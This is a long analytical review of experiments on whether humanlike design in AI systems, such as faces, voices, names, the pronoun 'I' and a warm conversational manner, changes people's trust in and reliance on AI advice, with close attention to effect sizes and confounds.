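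Much of the evidence in favour of humanlike bodies concerns trust alone. According to *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), Natarajan and Gombolay's *Effects of Anthropomorphism and Accountability on Trust in Human Robot Interaction* (2020) found that people who thought a robot more humanlike also trusted it more. This is a correlation between two impressions, so a halo effect could explain it. The 2023 paper also cites 2020 work by Kim and others, in which people trusted robots more when they were more humanlike because they thought them more intelligent. This finding fits the indirect route through perceived intelligence, but it covers only trust, not the decisions people made.

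*Playing Pairs with Pepper* (2018) compared two robots in a memory game. Participants trusted Pepper, which has a face, more than the machinelike Husky. The robots also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much the face contributed. Some participants relied on the robot completely, some consulted it, and others ignored it.

Two meta-analyses by Xu (2023) found that social cues had small effects overall, but that a social robot's face and movements had medium to large effects on trust and social presence. *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust* (Zhou, Zhao and Zhao, 2025), another meta-analysis, found that humanlike design affected trust more when the AI acted as a servant than when it acted as a collaborator. Appearance, movement and voice had more effect in studies with remote interaction than in face-to-face ones.

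The last result is a reason for caution about online experiments. Someone who sees a robot briefly on a screen can judge it by little except its appearance, while someone who works beside it can watch what it does. The large effects Xu found are compatible with the results of Kulms and Kopp if most of the pooled studies measured trust by questionnaire, as is usual.

Not every study finds an effect on trust. Cockram, Bartlett and McCarley report in *Simple manipulations of anthropomorphism fail to induce perceptions of humanness* that their changes to an automated agent neither made it seem more human nor improved trust in it. Because perceived human-likeness didn't change, the experiment can't test whether it affects trust, but it does show designers that adding a few humanlike features may have no effect. *Interactions with Pseudo Sapiens*, a thesis based on videos of artificial agents,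 found that users may be less likely to base their trust on an agent's humanlike body or behaviour than on its performance. Users also attributed much the same kind of mind to the agents, whatever the agents looked like.

BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety and health, ran two online studies that varied an AI system's name, appearance, voice and communication style. People judged the system more trustworthy when any of these was more humanlike. The effect was slightly stronger for voice, so appearance may not be the most important humanlike feature.

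### Faces on a panel of AI advisors

Most people who take advice from an AI never meet a robot, but they may well see a photograph or an avatar next to its answers. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested the effect of such images with panels of three AI advisors. Each participant, recruited in Japan, made 50 predictions about one of three questions: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to meet a partner again. Participants answered, read each advisor's prediction and reasons, and then answered again. Each advisor was right 70% of the time, slightly more often than participants were on their own.

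For one group, the advisors were plain AIs. For the other, each had a photograph of a human face, a human name and a conversational tone. A separate check confirmed that people found these advisors' way of speaking more humanlike and credited them more with intentions, emotions or personality. Participants switched to the view of the panel's majority at these rates:

| Task | Plain advisors | Humanlike advisors |
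|---|---|---|
| Income | 64% | 63% |
| Reoffending | 40% | 41% |
| Speed dating | 45% | 52% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, nor was the difference in participants' final accuracy. With only about 30 people in each cell, the margin of error for a single task is about 13 percentage points. Averaged over the three tasks, the humanlike advisors raised switching by about 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible. The researchers also recruited the second group later. They changed the face, name and tone together, so opposite effects could have cancelled out.

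Agreement among the advisors was much more strongly associated with switching. When all three plain advisors agreed on an income, participants who had answered differently switched 84% of the time, compared with 44% when the panel was split. The figures were 56% and 28% for reoffending, and 63% and 35% for speed dating. Some of this difference may be because unanimous cases were easier, but agreement, unlike a photograph, also gave participants a good reason to think the advice was correct.

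Perceived intelligence predicted switching less well here than in the drone experiments. On the reoffending task, people who felt that the AI was more intelligent than themselves switched more, whether the advisors were plain (r = 0.43) or humanlike (r = 0.48). On the other two tasks, the correlation was not significant for panels of three. The link may depend on the task, or the groups may have been too small to detect it.

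On the income task, the humanlike advisors may have had less authority. Participants who saw them felt more strongly that the decision was their own (3.87 against 3.14 on a scale from 0 to 6). Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that people see AI as especially competent with numbers, and that human cues weakened this impression. This explanation would fit the machine heuristic, although participants followed the advice just as often. On the speed-dating task, by contrast, participants thought the humanlike advisors could save them more effort.

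### Which tasks suit a body

Holbrook and colleagues think that people trust a robot when its features fit the job. A box with cameras looks well suited to reading aerial photographs, and a face would not make it seem more capable. For judging someone's intentions or conducting a negotiation, a robot with facial expressions and eye contact might seem more competent, and people would then rely on it more for that reason. Humanlike advisors had a slightly higher switch rate on speed dating, which is consistent with this explanation, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

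Only a few experiments vary the task. In *Experimental Investigation of Trust in Anthropomorphic Agents as Task Partners*, Maehigashi, Tsumura and Yamada (2022) had people do calculations and recognise emotions after seeing the answers of an AI, a human or a social robot. Trust in the robot generally fell between trust in the AI and trust in the human. This suggests that people see a humanlike robot as partly a machine and partly a person. If so, a humanlike body should raise trust on tasks where people prefer human advice and lower it on tasks where they prefer a computer's.

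A humanlike appearance may increase trust in household robots. The Debrief reports a study by researchers at the University of California, Merced, and Pennsylvania State University, the same two universities as in the drone experiments. The study asked about robots that would guard valuables or look after pets, children and elderly people. Whether the robot looked human was decisive in whether people trusted it, while its apparent gender had no effect. However, trusting a robot with these tasks is different from taking its advice, and people might reasonably think that arms and hands matter for the job.

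Investment advice fits the theory less well. Because the subject is numerical, a plain machine should have the advantage, but NIM, a German institute that studies consumer decisions, found the opposite. People who consulted a robot advisor found the recommendation more relevant and were more likely to choose machine-managed assets than people who used a text-based website. A robot differs from a website in many ways besides its body, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of appearance. Eye contact is a narrower feature, and participants who had it with the robot trusted it more and rated it as more competent. A robot's gaze isn't evidence of its skill with investments, so this humanlike cue may have created an unwarranted impression of competence.

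## Voices, names and the word "I"

Most chatbots have no body, but they usually have a name and call themselves "I", and many can now speak. In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) tested some of these features in a driving simulator. They randomly assigned 100 people to an ordinary car, a car that controlled its own steering and speed, or the same self-driving car with a woman's name, Iris, and a recorded human voice. Near the end of the drive, another car hit theirs in a nearly unavoidable crash. People in the Iris car blamed it less than people in the unnamed self-driving car blamed theirs, and they stayed calmer, judging by their heart rate and how startled they looked on video.

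However, their stated trust in Iris was not significantly higher (p = 0.14). Humanlike robot bodies usually had the opposite effect, raising trust ratings without changing decisions. But staying calm in a crash is not a decision, and a soothing voice might relax passengers without changing their opinion of the car.

The experiment can't show which feature mattered, because the name, gender and voice were introduced together. The speaker also differed, since the experimenter gave much the same information in the unnamed car that Iris gave in the named one.

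Waytz and colleagues measured "anthropomorphism" with four questions about how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. (Mao and colleagues adapted this scale for their translation tool.) Iris scored 7.3 out of 10 and the unnamed self-driving car 5.9. These questions are mostly about ability, so the name and voice seem to have made the car appear more intelligent. This fits the indirect route, in which presentation affects reliance through perceived intelligence.

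Waytz and colleagues also report a mediation analysis in which these ratings account for the effect on trust. But the analysis includes the ordinary car, which scored 2.6, so most of the variation in ratings comes from the difference between an ordinary car and one that drives itself, which people naturally think is smarter.

### Adding speech to text

In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) tested voice separately from wording. Their 2,165 American participants asked what looked like a language model 20 set questions, such as how hot chicken has to get to be safe to eat. Half only read the answers, and the rest also heard them in a synthetic female voice. Each answer began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

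Participants who heard the voice rated the system as slightly more humanlike, by about 0.7 points on a scale with a maximum of 25. They also rated its answers as more accurate. The effect on accuracy ratings was more positive for health questions and less positive for questions about medication and careers.

This is good evidence that a voice can make a system seem more competent. The researchers assigned the voice at random and kept the words identical, so the voice must have caused the higher accuracy ratings, although it was no guide to whether the answers were right. The study doesn't show that seeming more competent leads people to rely on a system more, because participants only rated the answers and never had to make a decision. The voice made no overall difference to whether they said they would check the answer elsewhere, which was the question closest to behaviour. It also didn't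 change how trustworthy they found the system.

Cohn and colleagues recommend giving a language model a voice only when the model is likely to be right. This recommendation seems premature when the only evidence is accuracy ratings.

Speech doesn't always make an assistant seem more human. In *Is voice really persuasive?*, a preregistered experiment with 450 people, participants found a text assistant more humanlike than a voice assistant, and this was associated with a better opinion of the brand and more interest in buying. In *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents*, however, 212 participants talked to an agent that recommended a camera, and they liked the brand more when the agent spoke with intonation suited to what they already knew than when it used text.

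*Disclosure By Design* (2026) describes the move from text to voice as a "discontinuous jump in risk", because speech gives a stronger impression of a person. The two shopping experiments suggest that the size of any jump depends on how good the voice is. Synthetic voices have improved quickly, so older studies that found no effect may understate the effect of current voices. But both shopping experiments measured attitudes and intentions, so they don't show whether a better voice makes people follow more advice.

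### "I" and "the system"

In the experiment by Cohn and colleagues, the system seemed no more human when it called itself "I" than when it called itself "the system", and the choice had no overall effect on rated accuracy. The abstract mentions an effect only for answers about medication, which participants rated as more accurate and less risky to rely on when they began with "I". But participants also rated answers about careers as less accurate and riskier with "I".

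Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" made the system sound like an expert in its answers about medication, which were detailed, and like someone giving an opinion in its answers about careers. This is plausible, but each topic had only four questions, so the pattern may not hold for other questions about medication or careers.

The test was also weak because "I" appeared once per answer, in an opening phrase that never changed, and participants may have stopped noticing it. Ordinary chatbots use the word in many ways, such as to claim understanding, apologise and give opinions. The words after "I" probably matter more than the pronoun, since Kim and colleagues found that people agreed with an AI less when it said "I'm not sure".

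Designers have long treated the pronoun "I" as important. Cohn and colleagues cite Apple guidelines for Siri that advised against personal pronouns. They also cite an older paper in which people said one reason they didn't see a computer as human was that it never called itself "I". In the only experiment they cite that varied pronouns, users preferred an agent that said "you" more often over one that said "I" more often. None of this shows that removing "I" would make people rely less on bad advice.

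There is even less evidence on names. The Iris car had both a name and a voice, and the advisors in Tsuchiya and Baba's panels had both names and faces, so the effect of the name can't be separated out. BAuA varied the name separately, but measured how trustworthy people found the system, not whether they relied on it. Cohn and colleagues describe a study of customer reviews of the Amazon Echo speaker, in which people who treated the device as a friend or family member were more likely to call it "Alexa" or "she". They may have used the name because they had grown fond of the device, so the study can't show that names create attachment.

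### A human voice with bad advice

Westby, Radke and colleagues varied both the voice and the quality of the advice in *How voice and helpfulness shape perceptions in human–agent teams*. Sixty-nine people, in 20 teams, had 40 minutes to solve a puzzle about cursed treasure chests. An AI assistant called the Puzzle Master gave each team six spoken clues, in either an actor's voice or a robotic one. The clues were either true or false. For instance, some teams heard, correctly, that the "octopus curse" depended on the distance between gems, while others heard that it depended on the gems' size.

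The table shows how much higher participants rated each version than the robotic voice with false clues:

| | Human-likeness (5 to 25) | Intelligence (5 to 25) | Trustworthiness (6 to 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human voice, false clues | +2.5 | +2.4 | +1.9 |
| Robotic voice, true clues | +3.5 | +6.5 | +15.6 |
| Human voice, true clues | +1.2 | +4.9 | +14.3 |

True clues greatly increased perceived intelligence and trustworthiness, while the voice had no significant effect on either. After 30 minutes, teams with true clues were 1.4 steps further through the seven-step puzzle. The voice made almost no difference to teams' progress, although with so few teams the experiment could have missed an effect of about one step.

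A human voice doesn't always make a system seem more humanlike. In the study by Westby and colleagues, it made the assistant seem more human when the clues were false, but less human when they were true. They suggest that people expected a human-sounding teammate to struggle with a hard puzzle as they did, and a robotic one to know the answers.

The comparison favours the clues, because true versus false is about as large a difference in quality as an experimenter can create. Teams could also check each clue against the puzzle. A voice might matter more when people cannot check what they are told, as is often the case with medical advice.

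### Decisions about symptoms

Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, tested this with current speech technology. Eighty-one people, most of them under 35, each read eight descriptions of symptoms and chose one of three diagnoses. They then heard an AI recommendation, which contradicted them half the time, and chose again. The AI spoke either in an expressive voice, with audible breaths and hesitations such as "ähm", or in a flat, slow, low-pitched one. Apart from the hesitations, the words were the same.

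Participants switched their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. The type of voice made no significant difference. Under the researchers' statistical model, a typical participant who was contradicted would switch about 45% of the time with the humanlike voice and 42% with the machinelike one. With 324 contradictions in total, the margin of error on that difference is roughly 11 percentage points, so a modest effect is still possible.

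Participants rated the humanlike voice as warmer, more pleasant and more trustworthy, but no more competent. This is the expected result if people follow advice mainly because the advisor seems competent. But the hesitations make the result harder to interpret, because listeners use pauses and fillers to judge how sure a speaker is. The humanlike voice may have gained influence by sounding human and lost some by sounding unsure. Participants also found both voices fairly artificial, so the experiment is weak evidence about a voice that people could mistake for a person's.

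An authoritative voice may have a much larger effect. *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the tone of a synthetic female voice speaking Mandarin could steer 36 listeners towards a particular answer or product. An authoritative tone raised the share who chose the target from 22.7% to 77.3% when they were asking questions, and from 2.9% to 61.7% when they were shopping. These are among the largest effects in a small experiment that tested many combinations, so the true effects are probably smaller. Friendly and emotional tones also influenced people, especially at moderate strength, but listeners preferred an authoritative voice for factual questions.

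An authoritative tone is a humanlike feature, but it also conveys that the speaker knows the answer, much like the words "I am certain". A rule against humanlike voices might therefore not solve the problem, because a plainly synthetic voice can sound certain too.

Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva (2024), in *Impact of Voice Fidelity on Decision Making*, varied the quality of synthetic speech in a listening test with 50 people. According to Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, the speech quality influenced participants' choices even though the options stayed the same.

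In experiments with live speech models, changing the voice can also change the words, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the voice. In the four-week trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), ChatGPT was instructed to express feelings and reflect the user's emotions when using the "engaging" voice, and to answer formally and concisely when using the neutral one. Recorded scripts avoid this problem but are less like a real conversation.

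### Gender, age and similarity

Many voice assistants sound like young women, which has led researchers to ask whether users apply stereotypes to them. In *Investigating How Perceived Voice Assistant Gender and Age Impact User Trust* (Goodman, 2024), 77 adults aged 18 to 30 and 73 aged 65 or over listened to four assistants give equivalent advice on where to seek treatment for medical symptoms. The assistants sounded like a younger woman, an older woman, a younger man and an older man.

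Participants trusted the younger man's voice more than the older man's or the younger woman's. But the differences in trust and in stated willingness to follow the advice were small, and Goodman found no consistent bias by gender or age. Participants trusted a voice more when they felt it was similar to them, but not significantly more when it matched their own gender and age. People may also feel similar to an assistant because they like its advice.

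*Digital Lyrebirds* tested an extreme form of similarity, a clone of the participant's own voice. As Jotwell describes the experiment, participants heard a message from a partner and then decided whether to send that partner money. They were more willing to send it when the message used the cloned voice. Whether they believed the partner was a person or an AI made no discernible difference.

This was a real decision, but it depended on whether the partner meant well, while relying on an advisor also depends on whether the advisor knows the answer. Cohn and colleagues describe an experiment in which people invested more with a system with a standard southern British accent than with one with a regional accent, but only when the system gave them good returns.

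### Enjoyment and security

In October 2026 the University of Kansas publicised *Sounds Good and Feels Better*, a study of voice assistants in the journal *Information & Management*. Andrew Chen, a professor at the university's business school, and colleagues analysed survey answers from 277 users. Those who found their assistant more humanlike enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Humanlike qualities had no direct link with perceived risk.

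A survey can't establish the headline's implication that the design caused users to ignore risks, and a halo effect could produce the same pattern. Trusting a speaker's security also differs from trusting its advice, since someone can be relaxed about it recording their conversations and still doubt its answers about medicine. The result does suggest that a pleasant voice may encourage people to keep using an assistant, which would give it more opportunities to advise them.

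AIhub's *Navigating the new era of commerce* (2024) describes a similar finding, in which people who listened to clips of Alexa, Google Home and Siri associated a humanlike voice with social presence and friendliness, and friendliness with safety. Both results are in tension with the machine heuristic, since people in the airline experiment were more willing to give their card details to a machine than to a human. Perhaps users like machines to be discreet but also like a human manner, and a friendly voice assistant seems to offer both.

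### What speech takes away

A voice adds a social cue, but an answer that people can only hear is also harder to skim, go back over or compare with another. Either the cue or this difficulty could lead people to believe more of what they hear, and each would need a different remedy.

Gaiser and Utz (2024), in *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, gave about 400 people in Germany six answers from a fictitious service called Yoursearch. Half of the participants read them as search results and half heard the same text from a smart speaker. Some answers were false, and one advised people who met a wolf to feed it. The researchers then repeated the experiment with another 398 people. Both times, participants found the spoken answers more credible. In the repeat, the average ratings out of 7 were:

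| | Read | Heard |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 5.84 | 5.94 |
| False answers | 5.24 | 5.56 |

Speech made little difference for accurate answers, where the gap of 0.10 is within the margin of error. Most of its advantage came from false answers, as in the first experiment. Listeners seem to have missed errors that readers caught. If the voice had simply made the speaker seem more capable or more human, it should have helped accurate and false answers about equally.

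Utz thinks both processes are at work. In conversation, people tend to assume that what they hear is true and don't ask for sources. Speech is also harder to process, and people find inconsistencies more easily in text they can reread. The experiments can't fully separate these explanations, or rule out that people think better of smart speakers than of search engines. But Cohn and colleagues kept the text on the screen while the voice read it, and participants still rated the answers as more accurate. The social cue therefore seems to have some effect on beliefs even when people can reread the text.

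Sources also seem to matter less in speech than in text. In both of Gaiser and Utz's experiments, listeners found an answer with no source about as credible as one from an official authority or public broadcaster. Readers rated the unsourced answers as less credible in the first experiment but not in the second. Smart speakers usually read out a single result, often without its source, so listeners may not notice that the source is missing.

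Showing a transcript with its source would restore sighted users' chance to check a spoken answer, whatever the voice sounded like. Blind users need other ways to check. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) describes how they test a system on something they already know, ask a sighted person or try a second device, though this may not settle the question. It also cites research in which blind and low-vision people who believed an image recogniser were almost as certain of its wrong answers as of its right ones.

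## Warmth, persona and conversational manner

A chatbot without a face or voice can still praise the user's question, add an emoji and call itself Alex. Kadambi and colleagues compared the effects of friendliness and ability by varying them separately in live text chats. They instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 model to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and, independently, minimal, medium or maximal competence. Fifty-eight people, mostly young adults, each talked to all nine versions about one topic, such as biology or relationships, and rated them on seven-point scales. Between the minimal and maximal levels, the ratings changed as follows:

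| Rating | More warmth | More competence |
|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | +1.31 | no significant change |
| Trust | +0.60 | +2.31 |
| Perceived warmth | +2.83 | +0.86 |
| Perceived competence | +0.40 | +2.97 |
| Usefulness | +0.53 | +3.02 |

Warmth, but not competence, made the chatbot seem more human. Competence had nearly four times as large an effect on trust as warmth did.

The study measured trust with a single question, "To what extent do you trust this AI?", and participants had no decision to make. Low competence also meant worse answers, as the usefulness ratings suggest, so lower trust in those versions is unsurprising. The step from minimal to medium competence accounted for 1.97 of the 2.31-point effect. The next step added only 0.34 points, less than the 0.54 points gained by making a cold chatbot moderately warm. Among chatbots that all give decent answers, a cold manner may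 therefore reduce trust more than a modest gap in ability does.

Some of warmth's effect on trust may come from perceived competence. Making the chatbot more competent raised trust by about 0.78 points for each point it added to perceived competence. Warmth raised perceived competence by 0.40 points and trust by 0.60, so at that rate the added perceived competence would account for about 0.31 points of the increase in trust. This calculation is rough, because more competent answers also seemed warmer. The instructions also defined warmth as including trustworthiness and sincerity, which may have inflated its effect on trust.

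Another 57 people talked to versions of a chatbot that differed in empathy. Versions instructed to take the user's perspective scored about 0.5 points higher on trust and 0.8 points higher on perceived competence. Versions instructed to share the user's feelings seemed more human but did not score significantly higher on either measure. Perhaps understanding the user builds trust because it is a sign of ability. A chatbot that misunderstands a question can't answer it well.

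### What people notice about a chatbot

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, asked users what makes a chatbot seem human. In their first study, 1,100 people in ten countries talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. Participants then described in their own words what had made it seem human or not. They mostly mentioned the conversation itself:

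- how well it flowed (32%)
- whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%)
- how fast it responded (23%)
- whether it seemed authentic (18%)

Only 9% mentioned intelligence, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, morality or warmth.

Yet 75% of the same people rated the chatbot as conscious when a questionnaire raised the subject, and 90% rated it as intelligent. The questionnaire may have prompted opinions about consciousness that participants would not otherwise have formed, which is another reason to doubt that such ratings show why people follow advice.

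However, people don't always know what influences them. Hardly anyone mentioned warmth, but it clearly raised perceived human-likeness when Kadambi and colleagues varied it. The percentages are also approximate because a language model sorted the answers into categories. Two human raters who sorted a sample of 100 often disagreed, with an average agreement of 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gap between conversation flow and consciousness is too large to be explained by inconsistent sorting, but the order of the top four categories could easily be different.

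Participants in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated the chatbot as more humanlike (3.98 out of 5) than those in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea did (3.29). Some of the gap may come from differences in how people use rating scales. About 76% of all participants said they would prefer an even more humanlike chatbot.

### A more humanlike chatbot in six countries

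For their second study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues recruited 2,400 people in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil, and randomly varied an AI's design and social behaviour. The more humanlike design had a name such as Alex, a human emoji, informal language and uneven response times, while the other had a robot emoji and gave quick, neutral replies. The AI either showed warmth and empathy and asked follow-up questions, or kept to a factual tone. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

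On a five-point scale, the version with both sets of features scored 0.39 points higher for human-likeness than the version with neither. Each set alone added about 0.2 points. Ratings of intelligence, competence and consciousness did not change significantly. The study therefore helps separate the two explanations, because any effect of the more humanlike version on trust would probably not have come from perceived competence.

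The researchers used a trust game to measure trust through behaviour. Each participant received 100 points, worth real money, and decided how many to send to the AI. The researchers tripled whatever the participant sent, and the AI decided how much to return. Participants sent almost exactly the same amount to the most humanlike version as to the least humanlike one, with a difference of 0.002 standard deviations (Cohen's d).

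An experiment that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one, so Schimmelpfennig and colleagues ran an equivalence test. They first chose the smallest effect that would matter, a d of 0.20. If the amounts people sent had a standard deviation of 30 points, this would be a difference of 6 points. They then tested two hypotheses, that the true effect was at least +0.20 and that it was −0.20 or lower. They rejected both, which means the true effect is probably somewhere in between and the two versions count as equivalent. With about 600 people per version, the 90% confidence interval ran from roughly −0.09 to 0.10, well inside the limits.

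That is strong evidence about this particular chatbot. But the humanlike features made it seem more human by only about a third of a standard deviation, partly because GPT-4o is sociable even without special instructions. A design that seemed much more human might still affect trust.

Sending money in this game also differs from taking advice, because the AI recommends nothing and participants have no answer of their own to give up. As in the experiment with cloned voices, they only have to judge whether their partner means well. The researchers told participants that the AI was trying to maximise its own points, which gave them good reason to expect little back, however friendly it had been. The game is a reasonable test of whether a friendly manner makes people expect goodwill, but poor evidence about whether they would believe the same chatbot about a drug's side effects.

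Humanlike design did increase engagement. Participants wrote more to the most humanlike version than to the least humanlike one (d = 0.25). The most humanlike version also wrote longer messages, without being instructed to, which may have prompted longer replies.

The study found different effects in different countries. In Brazil, humanlike features made people more willing to use the AI again, more likely to see it as a friend and more trusting of it in questionnaires. In Japan, the version with humanlike design but little sociability had the opposite effect on all three. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that the effects depend on culture, and recommend rules that account for local differences over general restrictions.

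This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The researchers compared three humanlike versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons. About five of them would be statistically significant by chance even if the features had no effect. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, enough to reliably detect effects of about 0.4 standard deviations, but not smaller ones. The researchers call the country results exploratory. Culture may well matter, but to show it, researchers would have to predict the Brazilian and Japanese results in advance and test those predictions in a new study.

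### An assistant that argues with experts

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) measured the decisions of 407 people in the United Kingdom about a fictional city, Harborview, that was planning an automatic flood barrier. Experts had assessed the project's risks and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an AI assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and decided again.

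Every version of the assistant used the same arguments. The warm versions added emojis and praise such as "Great question". The tailored versions mentioned the participant's work, studies or hobbies and drew analogies from them.

| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Switched from approval to rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, untailored | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 54% |
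| Warm, untailored | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 56% |

The plainest assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. It was significantly more persuasive than the versions that were only warm or only tailored, though its lead over the version with both features could be due to chance. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and personal references may have looked like attempts to persuade, or that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent, but they did not test either explanation. Tailoring also made the answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget, which may have weakened the arguments.

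Decisions varied much less. With the tailored and untailored versions combined, 57.0% of those who had first approved the budget switched after talking to a warm assistant, and 57.1% switched after talking to a neutral one. The margin of error on this difference is about 11 percentage points, so a moderate effect in either direction is still possible. Praise and emojis are unlikely to cause a large increase in reliance, at least in a task like this.

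No group decided a second time without talking to the assistant, so the experiment can't show exactly how many people the assistant persuaded. But only 9.5% of those who had first rejected the budget switched to approving it, so random changes of mind probably account for few of the switches. Because the scenario had no correct answer, following the assistant was reliance but not necessarily overreliance.

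Yazan and colleagues also measured two kinds of trust. Participants with more "competent trust" were more likely to side with the assistant at the end. "Emotional trust", or how secure and comfortable people felt about relying on the assistant, did not significantly predict their decisions. Neither warmth nor tailoring had a detectable effect on either kind of trust.

The competence scale's name is misleading. Its three items cover whether the assistant is unbiased, honest and has integrity, and none covers its knowledge of floods. Honesty would count as part of warmth in Fiske's model of social judgment. The result is therefore better read as showing that people who followed the assistant tended to think it was honest, not that perceived competence caused their reliance. They answered these questions only after deciding, and the link was only just significant (p = 0.040).

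### A friendly chatbot with wrong answers

An earlier experiment by the same three researchers is the main evidence here that warmth can increase reliance. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was right half the time. The warm chatbot gave the same answers as the neutral one, reworded with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" Participants could also search the web or use other chatbots.

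When the chatbot was wrong, participants' odds of choosing its answer were about twice as high if it was warm (p = 0.030). Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth contributes to overreliance by increasing agreement with wrong answers.

However, warmth increased agreement by nearly as much when the chatbot was right, with odds about 1.9 times as high (p = 0.057). Across all answers, the odds were about 1.6 times as high (p = 0.077). So the results don't suggest that warmth specifically hides errors. Warmth may make people slightly more likely to agree with any answer the chatbot gives, or the result may be chance. The calculation also controls for several ratings that participants gave after answering. Warmth might have changed those ratings, so the calculation is less reliable than a simple comparison of the two randomly assigned groups.

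Warmth did not significantly reduce people's accuracy, even on questions the chatbot got wrong. Each question had four options, so some people who agreed with a wrong answer from the warm chatbot might otherwise have chosen a different wrong answer.

Beliefs about the chatbot's ability had a much stronger link with agreement. After each question, participants rated how difficult they thought it was for the chatbot. When this rating was one standard deviation higher, the odds of agreeing were about 84% lower, a stronger link than the one between agreement and whether the chatbot was right. Participants may have given some of these ratings to justify the answer they had just chosen, but the result fits the idea that people rely on an AI partly when they think it can handle the question.

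These researchers' two experiments differ in ways that might explain their results. In the flood experiment, people argued with the assistant over a judgment that had no right answer. In the fact-checking experiment, they often knew nothing about the subject and could accept an answer without a conversation. A friendly tone may influence people more when they have little else to judge an answer by. That would be consistent with *REL-A.I*, in which greetings slightly increased reliance on answers that players could not see.

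All these experiments changed a chatbot's tone through instructions or rewriting. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which training a model to be warm also made it less accurate, so results from rewritten answers may understate the harm from models trained to be warm.

### Financial advice from "David" or "bot#156"

*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) studied whether humanlike design makes advice seem less risky. In the study, 1,256 people asked a simulated financial advisor how to invest their savings. The advisor had either a photograph of a man or a picture of a computer, was called either "David" or "bot#156", and wrote in either a friendly or a machinelike style. After hearing its recommendation, participants rated how humanlike the advisor seemed, how much they trusted it and how risky it would be to follow the advice.

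The experiment is one of the few to separate the effect of the name from that of the other features. The name made almost no difference to perceived human-likeness (0.01 points on a seven-point scale). The photograph added 0.20 points, which was borderline significant, and the friendly style added 0.29. An advisor with David's name and photograph but machinelike language seemed no more human than one that was machinelike in every respect. Writing style therefore mattered more than a persona, although its effect was also small.

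Reani and colleagues report that anthropomorphism reduces perceived risk by increasing trust, but they base this on comparing participants who found the advisor more or less humanlike, whichever version they had seen. The advisor's randomly assigned features had no significant effect on either kind of trust the researchers measured. If anthropomorphism does have the reported effect, a friendly advisor might lead people to take risks they don't recognise.

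These participants' answers suggest two opposing links. Each extra point of perceived human-likeness went with 0.218 points more cognitive trust, and each point of cognitive trust went with 0.320 points less perceived risk. With cognitive trust held constant, however, each point of perceived human-likeness went with 0.154 points *more* perceived risk. Together:

overall link = 0.154 + (0.218 × −0.320) = 0.084

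People who found the advisor more humanlike saw slightly more risk overall. Perceiving the advisor as humanlike lowered perceived risk only through cognitive trust. Affective trust, the feeling of being cared for, was linked to slightly more perceived risk in some analyses and had no significant link with it in others.

The pattern varied with how much participants said they knew about finance. Among those with little knowledge, the route through cognitive trust was stronger (−0.093) and the direct link was not significant (0.042). Among the more knowledgeable, the trust route was weaker (−0.060) and the direct link was larger (0.161). A humanlike manner could therefore reassure novices and make experts suspicious, which is a plausible concern because novices are also less able to spot bad advice.

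But these figures can't establish it, because participants gave all the ratings in one sitting, and a halo effect could explain why the same people found the advisor both humanlike and reliable. The study also doesn't show whether a lower perceived risk would have led anyone to follow the advice, since nobody had to invest anything and people may reasonably choose an investment they think is risky.

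### Comparing the experiments

The experiments changed different things and measured different outcomes, which explains much of the apparent disagreement between them:

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Ratings | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadambi and colleagues | Friendliness and quality of answers | Warmth: more humanlike, slightly more trust. Competence: much more trust | None |
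| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, second study | Name, emoji, timing, informality, empathy | More humanlike, no more competent | Same amount of money sent |
| Yazan and colleagues, flood budget | Praise, emojis, personal references | No detectable change in trust | No detectable change |
| Yazan and colleagues, fact-checking | Praise, emotional words, emojis | Warmer | More agreement with wrong answers |
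| Reani and colleagues | Name, photograph, style of writing | Slightly more humanlike, no detectable change in trust | None |

Only the two experiments by Yazan and colleagues measured whether people followed advice, and they disagree.

The results support perceived competence more than warmth as a cause of reliance, but by less than a quick reading suggests. Kadambi and colleagues varied competence by making the answers better or worse, which gave people a good reason to change their level of trust, while the humanlike features in the other experiments were mostly superficial. A fairer comparison would keep the answers identical and vary the chatbot's warmth and *apparent* competence equally noticeably.

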